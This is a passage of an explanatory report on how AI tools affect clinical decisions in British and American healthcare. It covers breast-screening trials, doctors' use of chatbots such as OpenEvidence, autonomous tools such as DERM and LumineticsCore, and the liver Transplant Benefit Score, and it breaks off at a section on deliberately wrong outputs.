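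American experience also shows that marking suspicious areas on a mammogram isn't enough to improve detection. Most US centres spent years using earlier software that did this. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without that software and found no improvement in accuracy. Today's software is much better at finding cancers, so the result doesn't settle whether the newer tools help, but it does show that a tool can become widely used before anyone establishes that it works.

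### Can software replace the second reader?

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden, which also uses double reading. The MASAI trial there randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on the images.

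Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled only slightly more women. The extra detections may not all benefit patients, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating those means unnecessary surgery.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In MASAI's final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that removing many second readings did not cause a large increase in missed cancers. Swedish women are screened more often than British women, so British figures could differ.

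In Aberdeen, the GEMINI evaluation used software called Mia on the mammograms of almost 11,000 women. Two people still read every image. If both saw nothing but the software flagged something, clinicians looked again. They found 11 more cancers this way, about 1 for every 1,000 women screened. Those women would otherwise have been given the all-clear, so the software clearly changed their treatment.

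GEMINI also estimated that if the software replaced some human readings as well as adding its own, screening could find about a tenth more cancers with around 30% less reading and little change in recalls. Screening in Aberdeen did find the extra cancers, but the saving in work was only projected, because staff had done all their usual reading.

A large NHS study of Google's breast-screening software had similarly promising results. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), the software identified more invasive cancers than human readers did, with fewer false positives. It also picked up 25% of the interval cancers, which were in women whose mammograms human readers had passed as normal.

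The study also found that the software and a human reader disagreed more often than two humans did, so the service more often needed another specialist to arbitrate. If two people disagreed about 40 of every 1,000 women, and a person and the software disagreed about 200, the number of human readings would fall from 2,040 to 1,200. That 41% reduction is large, but smaller than the 50% one might expect from replacing one of two readers. The reduction in work would be smaller still if arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading.

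Arbitration also limits the software's influence. If the software flags a woman whom the first reader has cleared, a specialist may still overrule it, in which case the flag only adds to the specialist's workload. Some of the interval cancers that the software picked up might have been dismissed at this stage.

### The EDITH trial

The EDITH trial, which has £10 million of government funding, will test AI in routine British breast screening. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Nearly 700,000 women are expected to take part over three years. Their appointments will be the same as usual, and they can opt out.

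The researchers have tested four AI systems for accuracy. They will now study whether one specialist, instead of two, can read most images with the systems' help. NHS England says that a specialist will still see every scan and that staff will continue to make all clinical decisions.

That assurance is accurate but incomplete. Michelle Mitchell, the head of Cancer Research UK, described the trial as testing AI as a second pair of eyes. In NHS breast screening, a person already does that job, so the software would replace a check, in the terms of the first section. The remaining specialist would often be the only human who could notice the software's mistakes.

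If the sites follow MASAI and use the software's risk score to choose which images get a second specialist, that score will determine how many people look at each woman's mammograms. A woman with a low score and a faint tumour would then depend on one specialist, who may have seen the score before looking closely at the images.

Less than 1% of women who attend have cancer, so even a trial of this size will need time to show whether single reading misses more cancers. Women who join in the third year will not be due for their next screening until about 2032, so a complete count of interval cancers won't be possible much before then. EDITH should have results on recalls, detection and workload earlier.

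NHS England says that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients, which probably means freeing some of each person's hours. The NHS carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year. Assuming a reading takes 90 seconds, removing the second reading for every woman would save about 52,500 hours a year, roughly the work of 33 full-time staff. That would be valuable in a service that is short of readers, but it is a small part of the radiology workforce.

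The Royal College of Radiologists expresses a similar reservation in *Real potential but not a quick fix*. It welcomes the start of recruitment for the EDITH trial but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce delays. The college's president, Stephen Harden, had already said of the chest X-ray rollout that AI should support doctors rather than replace their expert judgement. If EDITH succeeds, the NHS will have to decide whether that principle requires two doctors or only one to read each mammogram.

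## Do chatbots used by hospital doctors alter treatment?

Chatbots very probably alter some patients' treatment in American hospitals, and perhaps in British ones, because doctors often ask them what to prescribe or do next. But no published trial in either country's hospitals appears to have measured how many orders or prescriptions changed as a result. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors working through written cases and from studies in Kenyan clinics.

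### How chatbots reach doctors

Some hospitals supply a language model themselves. In 2024, nearly a third of American hospitals had generative AI built into their records systems, where it can summarise a patient's chart or draft a note.

Many doctors began using chatbots without waiting for their hospital to choose one. Executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned in a meeting with OpenEvidence that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used its app regularly, according to the Miami Herald. The app, which is free for health professionals, searches medical journals and guidelines and then uses a language model to write an answer with links to the studies. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence began by selling advertisements and has more recently signed deals with hospitals. The FDA does not regulate such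 services.

Doctors also use general chatbots through their own accounts. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT for verified American clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

A chatbot's influence on treatment is hard to trace when the hospital doesn't control the chatbot. The doctor in the first section asked a chatbot which antibiotic suited a patient with poor kidney function. If she asked through the hospital's system, the hospital could match her question to the prescription that followed. If she asked on her phone, the patient's record would show the prescription but not her question. The chatbot company's log may not help either, because some hospitals tell doctors to leave out anything that identifies the patient. MaineHealth gives this advice about OpenEvidence, according to Mint's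 *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*.

### What doctors use them for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) separates clinical questions from paperwork. About 1,340 doctors said which AI tools they used in their practice:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
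| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Looking up research was the fastest-growing use and the one closest to asking OpenEvidence a question. The association says in its summary that over 80% of doctors use AI, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, and 72% used at least one tool. Only about a quarter of the doctors surveyed worked in a hospital practice, so these figures are a rough guide to hospital medicine.

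British figures are lower and older. In a June 2025 survey by the Royal College of Physicians, whose members are mostly hospital specialists, 16% of respondents used AI tools in their clinical practice every day, another 15% used them every week, and nearly two-thirds used them rarely or never. The question covered all AI, including software that reads scans. Only 571 of the 18,808 members the college emailed (about 3%) answered it, so doctors with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

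The college also reports that almost seven in ten of the 305 people who answered the question were using personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot for clinical questions. If the others skipped it because they used nothing, the share of all respondents was nearer 37%. Fewer than 23 of 317 reported a language model inside the patient record. British doctors who consulted a chatbot in 2025 were therefore mostly using one that their hospital had not supplied.

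The most detailed data on what doctors ask come from OpenEvidence's own logs, which researchers analysed in *JAMA* in October 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 952,008 American clinicians asked 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of doctors' questions, and diagnosis for 13.9%. In June 2026, the average active user asked 39.5 questions, which works out at about 13 on treatment.

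Doctors often asked about fields other than their own. About 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics. A surgeon has good reason to look up how to adjust a patient's diabetes drugs, but is less likely than a diabetes specialist to notice a wrong answer.

Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, and the company supplied the data. The larger limitation is that a doctor's question to OpenEvidence doesn't show that the answer changed a decision. One doctor in the NBC News report that Mint summarises used OpenEvidence to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan instead of an X-ray, but might have ordered the CT anyway.

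### The Boston emergency study

The best-known comparison of a language model with doctors appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Using the information available at triage, the model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two doctors, according to Hoodline (2026).

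*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the study, with 79 cases. The model and the doctors received the same written information at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment and admission to hospital. Each gave up to five possible diagnoses, and a list counted as a success if it included the right one. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

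The model's lead narrowed as more information was added to the records. In the earlier version, it succeeded in 80% of cases by admission, compared with 76% and 68% for the two doctors. At triage, the model also had the nurse's note and chosen urgency level, so its answers built on the nurse's assessment of the patient.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to emergency departments. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, who do not normally diagnose patients from a triage note. They also could not see or question the patients, which a doctor on duty would do. The hospital admitted all the patients, so the results do not cover the many people who go home.

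The answers did not affect any patient's care, because the hospital had already treated everyone. Even a better list of diagnoses might not have changed the initial treatment. A feverish, confused patient may get the same antibiotics and fluids whether the doctor suspects pneumonia or a kidney infection. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often centre on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next.

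OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has since replaced it, so today's models would probably do better on the same test. That wouldn't show that they help patients. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said the result does not mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care", in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*

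### Are the answers safe to follow?

Studies conflict on which chatbots give the best answers. Palmer describes a June 2026 study from NYU Langone Health in which general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI beat OpenEvidence and a rival medical service on three sets of questions. OpenEvidence objected that two of the sets might have been in the general models' training data. A second group then compared answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users, and doctors rated OpenEvidence's answers above those of three general models. But OpenEvidence had proposed that comparison and supplied the questions.

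*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated July 2026) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a GP or other generalist had written to a specialist for advice. Panels of doctors rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers then checked which actions each system recommended.

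Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four medical services, including OpenEvidence, had the lowest rates, at 2.9% to 5.4%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. This weakens the argument that doctors can check the software's advice. A doctor may recognise a dangerous dose and can look up a cited study, but has no citation to check for a test that the chatbot never mentioned. Some of the omissions may be less serious than they were scored, because the strict automatic grader often penalised answers for leaving out counselling or follow-up that a doctor would arrange anyway.

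### Doctors working with a chatbot

A chatbot's accuracy alone doesn't show what doctors do with its answers. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues ran two early randomised trials, published in 2024 and 2025, in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. One trial covered diagnosis and the other covered management, such as choosing the next test or treatment. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early release of o1. The table shows median scores.

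| | Diagnosis (6 cases) | Management (5 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

GPT-4 hardly improved the doctors' diagnostic scores, although it scored far higher than they did when used alone. The doctors must often have asked it the wrong questions or rejected good answers. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on management, which suggests that it changed some of their plans. These trials are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and many more doctors have practice with chatbots.

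Wu and colleagues ran a newer trial with 101 American generalists and GPT-5.4. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans were modestly better in both sets of cases where doctors had access to AI, but the doctors still scored below the leading models working alone.

The chat records help explain why. Doctors who used the model averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's advice alone. But a doctor who leaves out a suggestion hasn't necessarily rejected it, since she may not bother to write down advice she would give any patient.

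Doctors who actually used AI outscored those who did not by a wider margin than the randomised comparison showed. This gap is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more thorough in other ways. The cases also came from outpatient care, where a doctor has days to think, so the results may not apply well to a busy ward.

The preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a language model influences doctors' answers. Across 736 answers, the 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model. That is a net gain of about 87 correct answers, so at least 12% of the answers changed, although doctors might have corrected a few on a second look anyway.

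In the same study, doctors who were wrong at first switched to the model's correct advice 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation, and 34% if it did not. But when the advice was wrong, a citation cut the share who resisted it from 92% to 35%. This is a concern for services such as OpenEvidence, which advertise their references to doctors.

Doctors may also treat a chatbot's advice much like a colleague's. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which doctors who teach internal medicine in hospitals adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist. This finding compares perceived sources of advice, so it doesn't show how many of the doctors would have done the same thing without any.

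### Trials with real patients

The largest trial in live care took place in primary care clinics in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to use the electronic record with or without a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the group with the model and 2.0% of the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the model may have helped a little or not at all.

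In an earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors checked 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of the records. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In another 118 cases, clinicians removed a risk that had been in their original notes. The tool seems to have influenced care for better and for worse, though the notes do not prove what treatment patients received.

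Kenyan clinics differ from American and British hospitals in staffing, patients and access to specialists, so the size of these effects may be different there. A few results from American and British hospitals involve language models built into other tools, such as the sepsis program in San Diego. There is little research on the chatbots themselves. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven studies of OpenEvidence up to January 2026. One registered trial will compare it with ChatGPT, but according to the Veeva registry entry, the trial involves 56 doctors solving past cases over Zoom.

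### Summaries and drafted notes

A language model can also affect treatment without recommending anything. Suppose a doctor reads the model's one-page summary instead of a patient's 400-page record. If the summary leaves out a severe reaction to penicillin, she may prescribe the drug. An override log would not record the mistake, because the model made no recommendation for her to override.

Drafted notes can have a similar effect on the next doctor. A doctor might tell a patient that her breathlessness is "possibly" heart failure, and the draft might omit "possibly". If nobody corrects it, the ward team could continue heart failure drugs that the first doctor started only as a precaution. Another language model may later summarise the note, making the uncertain diagnosis look established.

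More than a quarter of the American doctors surveyed use AI to summarise charts, and about as many use it for notes, but the American Medical Association's report gives no error rates for either. In the Kenyan review, the model invented or distorted something in 3.4% of cases, most often by expanding an abbreviation wrongly or getting a drug's name wrong. Similar errors could matter in a summary because "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), which need different treatment.

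Some evidence also suggests that doctors are not easily influenced by chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from outside the US and UK, tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Specialists' notes did not differ significantly between the groups in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But they looked for a consistent pattern across the notes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

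### Why nobody has counted the changes

Researchers and companies both told Palmer that the most important question is how the tools affect patients. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of Wu's colleagues, said the technology changes faster than randomised trials can be completed. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, suggested comparing readmissions, errors and deaths between health systems that adopted different tools. Such comparisons would be hard to interpret, because hospitals that buy different software also differ in many other ways.

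Chen's objection applies best to trials that wait for deaths or readmissions. Prescriptions change within minutes, so a hospital could count the changes in a few weeks. It would be harder to find a comparison group of doctors who don't use a chatbot, because if a hospital switched off its own on half its wards, many doctors on those wards would still have OpenEvidence on their phones.

The Jersey cardiologists avoided this problem by writing down a treatment plan before they saw a heart score, so each doctor served as their own comparison. For perhaps one question in fifty, a chatbot could ask for the doctor's intended treatment both before and after it answers.

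## Where does software act without a clinician checking each case?

Software acts alone in only a few services, where it mostly determines who sees a specialist. In some English hospitals, a skin cancer tool takes patients off the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at their photographs. In the United States, another tool diagnoses diabetic eye disease in family doctors' offices. Neither selects a treatment. The formula that offers donated livers to British patients comes closer to doing so, although it isn't AI and the transplant team can decline the liver.

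### How DERM discharges a patient

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Hospitals want it because GPs refer far more people for suspected skin cancer than dermatologists can easily see. About 6% of these urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. In 2021 the English NHS had 659 consultant dermatologists, with another 159 posts vacant.

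Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* (2024) and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describe what happens to a patient:

1. A GP refers the patient, who fills in a questionnaire about their medical history.
2. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion, using a smartphone with a magnifying lens that shows the upper layers of the skin.
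3. DERM gives the lesion a suspected diagnosis, such as melanoma (the deadliest common skin cancer), a pre-cancer or a harmless mole.
4. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with a letter about what changes to watch for.

A hospital can have a dermatologist also check the cases that DERM labels benign, which the NHS calls a second read. Without a second read, no clinician checks those cases.

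DERM is only for adults, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails. NHS England recommends a second read for every patient with black or brown skin, and asks hospitals to get each patient's informed consent before using the software. The data-protection rules on automated decisions would probably require explicit consent anyway.

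Chelsea and Westminster Hospital was discharging patients this way by December 2024. A second hospital in the trust followed in July 2025, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). In October 2026, DERM began rolling out across 18 trusts in South East England, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*. Skin Analytics (2026) says this gives a further 9 million people access to faster checks, but that is roughly the region's population, most of whom will not need a skin cancer referral in any given year.

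### What NICE allowed in 2025

NICE first proposed that DERM needed more research. A review panel then decided that NICE's committee had not followed its own framework for early decisions, and in May 2025 NICE conditionally recommended the software for three years. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, hospitals may use DERM within a service where dermatologists already assess photographs, but hospitals should monitor its accuracy and have a health professional review cases involving black or brown skin.

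The caution about skin colour comes from a lack of data. In one of the main studies, no patients had black skin, and in another, 1% did. The company's later figures show no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on.

NICE's recommendation allows DERM to be used autonomously, but it is not yet clear whether this improves care. NICE still wants to know how DERM compares with a good service in which dermatologists assess the photographs themselves, and whether it saves them time overall. Some patients who leave the urgent pathway have other skin conditions that need treatment, so they may simply move to a slower waiting list.

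The conditions also leave hospitals some discretion. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* points out that NICE's safeguards are guidance, which hospitals can consider locally, and that the company is responsible for producing evidence. NHS England suggests that hospitals start with a second read and drop it once they are confident in how they use the software, but it does not set an error rate they must reach first.

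### How many cancers does DERM miss?

The best evidence on which cancers DERM would miss without a clinician's check comes from hospitals where dermatologists still reviewed the lesions it labelled benign. Any patient whose cancer they caught would have been sent home if the hospital had relied on the software alone.

NIHR ARC KSS's government-commissioned *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* covered four NHS sites. Reviewers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges, or 36%, which implies a total of about 2,100. Seven of the 754 were cancers, or about 1 for every 300 proposed discharges. Most of the seven were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread.

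In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate of missed cancers at a hospital in Greater Manchester. Dermatologists there reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and did not send the patient straight to a clinic. Four lesions that DERM had labelled benign were cancers: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma, which is more likely to spread. That is at least 1 in 78, though four cases are too few to give a precise rate. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

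The manufacturer has much more data. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, written entirely by employees of the manufacturer, Skin Analytics (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues), covers 150,854 NHS patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. When DERM ruled out skin cancer, it was right 99.5% of the time, so about 1 in 200 of those lesions was a cancer. For melanoma alone, the figure was about 1 in 1,000. But discharging everybody would be right 94% of the time, because cancer is rare among referrals.

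Human reviewers therefore catch cancers that DERM misses, but they also send many healthy people for further assessment. Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions, 60 of which are cancers. Going by NICE's figures, it would miss about 3 cancers on its own and about 1 with a second read. In the company's economic model, DERM correctly identifies 42% of harmless lesions, so the reviewer would have about 400 proposed discharges to check. If the reviewer overturned 36% of these, about 140 people would be sent to a dermatologist to find 2 more cancers.

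Those 140 appointments could delay other patients' diagnoses. In 2023–24, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer. A hospital with a long backlog might therefore find more cancers early by dropping the second read, but nobody seems to have shown this.

HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites where skin software, evidently DERM, discharged people without a clinician reviewing the decision. It discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no harm in the follow-up available. That is reassuring for fast-growing cancers, but a basal cell carcinoma can take years to become a problem. Once nobody reviews the discharged cases, a hospital learns about a missed cancer only if the patient comes back.

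The researchers estimated that the software saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments. Having a dermatologist look at photographs also saves time, so a comparison with that kind of service would be fairer and would show a smaller gain.

A dermatologist would also have discharged many of these patients. If reviewers would have overturned 36% of these discharges, as in the four-site evaluation, then letting the software act alone changed the next step for roughly one patient in ten. Most of those patients had a harmless lesion that a dermatologist would otherwise have seen.

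### Diabetic eye disease in American clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye (diabetic retinopathy), often without symptoms until people begin to lose their sight. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets ordinary clinic staff test for it. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes unless the photographs are too poor. If it detects more than mild disease, it recommends referral to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, it recommends another test in a year.

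The FDA authorised LumineticsCore in April 2018. It was the first AI product that could make a diagnosis at the clinic without a doctor's input, according to *OSF Healthcare’s Journey with LumineticsCore*, a page from the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics.

The authorisation was based on a trial at 10 primary care sites, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The researchers, led by the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, compared the software's results for 819 of them with expert readings of more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software found the disease about as reliably as the FDA had asked for, but the trial did not test whether using it reduced blindness.

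Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* claims that the software avoided 91% of unnecessary specialist visits in the trial. That figure appears to be the software's specificity. It would measure avoided visits only if every healthy patient would otherwise have seen a specialist, but many Americans with diabetes never have the yearly eye test that guidelines recommend.

For those patients, the main benefit is that they get tested at all. A randomised trial at Johns Hopkins, published in 2024, offered the software to half of 164 young people with diabetes, and everyone in that half had the test. Staff referred the rest to an eye specialist, but only 22% of them completed an examination within six months. Of the 25 patients whose software result was abnormal, 16 went on to see a specialist.

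Digital Diagnostics, the manufacturer of LumineticsCore, says more than 70 American health systems use the software. It says one of them, OSF HealthCare in Illinois, has tested over 8,000 people since May 2022, and 22% tested positive for retinopathy. If the software was as accurate there as in the original trial, about a third of those positive results were false, and it missed the disease in about 170 other people.

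An eye specialist will examine the patients with false alarms and can correct the mistake. For the 170 or so patients who were wrongly cleared, the next chance to catch the error is their next test. Neither result determines treatment, because a specialist who confirms the disease still chooses between monitoring, injections and laser treatment.

In England's national screening programme for people with diabetes, up to three trained people grade each patient's retinal photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Scotland's programme has used an older automated grader since about 2011 to clear photographs that show no disease, so a form of unsupervised screening was routine in Britain long before DERM.

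### Does anyone leave normal chest X-rays unread?

No American or British hospital appears to issue normal chest X-ray reports without a human reader, although some research titles suggest otherwise. The unread X-ray in the first section's table is therefore still a hypothetical example.

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) examines software that scored X-rays from GPs' patients for signs of abnormality at hospitals in Somerset and West Yorkshire. The two trusts used the software as decision support, so the paper estimates what autonomous reporting could do. A Birmingham team ran a similar test by comparing software results with 82,761 X-ray reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

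In a Danish study, software could have reported 11.6% of outpatients' chest X-rays as normal by itself. The researchers still suggested that radiologists keep reading those X-rays in the next, larger trial, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Oxipit, which sells ChestLink, says in its *UKIO 2024 highlights* that the product can report up to 40% of normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved.

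ChestLink has had European approval since 2022, and Britain still accepts European device approvals. The main obstacle in Britain is therefore radiation law, which requires a person to evaluate every X-ray. In the United States, no company seems to have FDA authorisation for a product that replaces a clinician's usual reading.

The UK restriction on software reading X-rays by itself doesn't apply to DERM, which uses phone camera images and therefore no radiation. As a result, the law allows software to rule out melanoma by itself but not a broken rib on an X-ray, a distinction that has little to do with how dangerous a mistake would be.

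Missed cancers are still a good medical reason to be careful with chest X-rays. In LungIMPACT, 22 patients were found to have lung cancer after a human reader reported an abnormality on an X-ray that the software had classed as normal. They would have been given the all-clear if the hospitals had left those X-rays unread. Products such as ChestLink are meant to clear only the X-rays they can classify as normal with the most certainty, which should reduce such errors but would also save less work.

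### The formula that offers a liver

The Transplant Benefit Score determines treatment more directly than any of these tools. It is a conventional statistical formula, with no machine learning, and NHS Blood and Transplant has used it since March 2018 to decide which adult on the waiting list is offered a particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* explains that the scheme covers livers from brain-dead donors and mainly offers them to named patients. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a transplant centre, which picks the patient.

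Statisticians built one model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long they survive after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions over the next five years:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Suppose that Ann would live for 1 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4 with one, a benefit of 3 years. Bob is less ill and would live for 3.5 years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a benefit of 1 year. Carl is the most ill and would live for 6 months without a transplant but only 2 years with one, a benefit of 1.5 years. Ann gets the offer because the formula weighs need against the chance of success, and her benefit is the largest.

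The inputs to the score include the patient's age, time on the list and blood results, along with facts about the donor, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*. A patient's score therefore changes with each liver. The British Liver Trust explains that the person with the highest score in the country gets the offer.

The main complaint is that this works against younger adults. A 25-year-old may be strong enough to survive some years with a failing liver, which lowers her expected benefit from a transplant. She might live 40 years with a new liver, but the formula ignores everything after the fifth year. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, evened out death rates across age groups and reduced short-term deaths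 on the waiting list.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the scheme should equalise. The scheme did well if everyone should have a similar chance of surviving the wait. But a five-year limit is hard to defend if a death at 25 is worse than a death at 65 because the patient loses more years of life. Choosing between these views is a value judgement, which the designers of the score made when they set the limit.

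NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians and advisers have defended the scheme's results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that fewer patients died waiting in its first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. They add that the organisation investigates signs that the scheme may disadvantage some patients. These findings address whether the scheme saves lives overall, but not the complaint about age.

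People also have to maintain the score regularly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that an attempt to update the score's estimates produced unexpected results. The advisers traced part of the problem to the years from which the model's baseline patients were drawn, and agreed to use a more recent group.

A later change gave priority to some critically ill patients whose long-term liver disease had suddenly worsened. Doctors had previously considered many of them too sick for a transplant, and 70% died within 28 days. Many were in their thirties or forties, according to Royal Free London's *Survival against odds*, so the change helps some younger patients. The scheme is under review again.

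Doctors decide who joins the waiting list, and the patient's own team can refuse a liver that looks unsuitable, for example because it is too fatty. But the surgeon can't normally give that liver to another patient she thinks needs it more, because the formula determines who is next.

### Insurers' algorithms

In the United States, software used by insurers can also determine whether they pay for care. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged that the insurer used these estimates to override doctors and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to continue without ruling on whether the allegations are true. Senate investigators found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's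 refusal rate for nursing home and rehabilitation care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but they did not show that nH Predict caused the rise. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the pilot use AI to check requests for certain procedures and earn a share of the money saved, though a clinician must review any refusal. Federal rules also require private Medicare plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and since 2025 California has required a licensed professional to make any refusal on medical grounds.

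### What patients think of unsupervised AI

Very few British people want AI to act alone when pollsters ask in general terms. In a poll of 1,021 adults commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists in December 2024, only 5% backed fully autonomous AI, according to Healthcare Management's *Over 40% of patients unaware of how AI is being used*, while 39% preferred radiologists to use it as an extra tool and 36% would let it work independently if a clinician reviewed the result afterwards. King's College London's *Doctors stay, AI assists* also reports that most people are comfortable with AI as a tool but not as the decision-maker.

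Patients with a worrying mole seem more willing. At the two hospital sites that HealthDay describes, 86% of patients consented to a decision by software alone. The two results are compatible, because someone who would prefer a doctor may still accept the software if it means a quicker answer. The groups also differ, since people answering a poll are not waiting for an appointment.

Patients who consent to being assessed by DERM may still not trust its result. Members of the public on NICE's committee worried that people it cleared might therefore go back to their GP. If many do, GPs will take on some of the work that DERM saves dermatologists.

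## Do clinicians notice and overrule the software when it is wrong?

Clinicians catch some of the software's mistakes and accept many others. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave them wrong outputs. In some of these, even very experienced specialists did much worse than usual. In other experiments, clinicians ignored advice that would have made them more accurate.

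### Wrong outputs supplied on purpose

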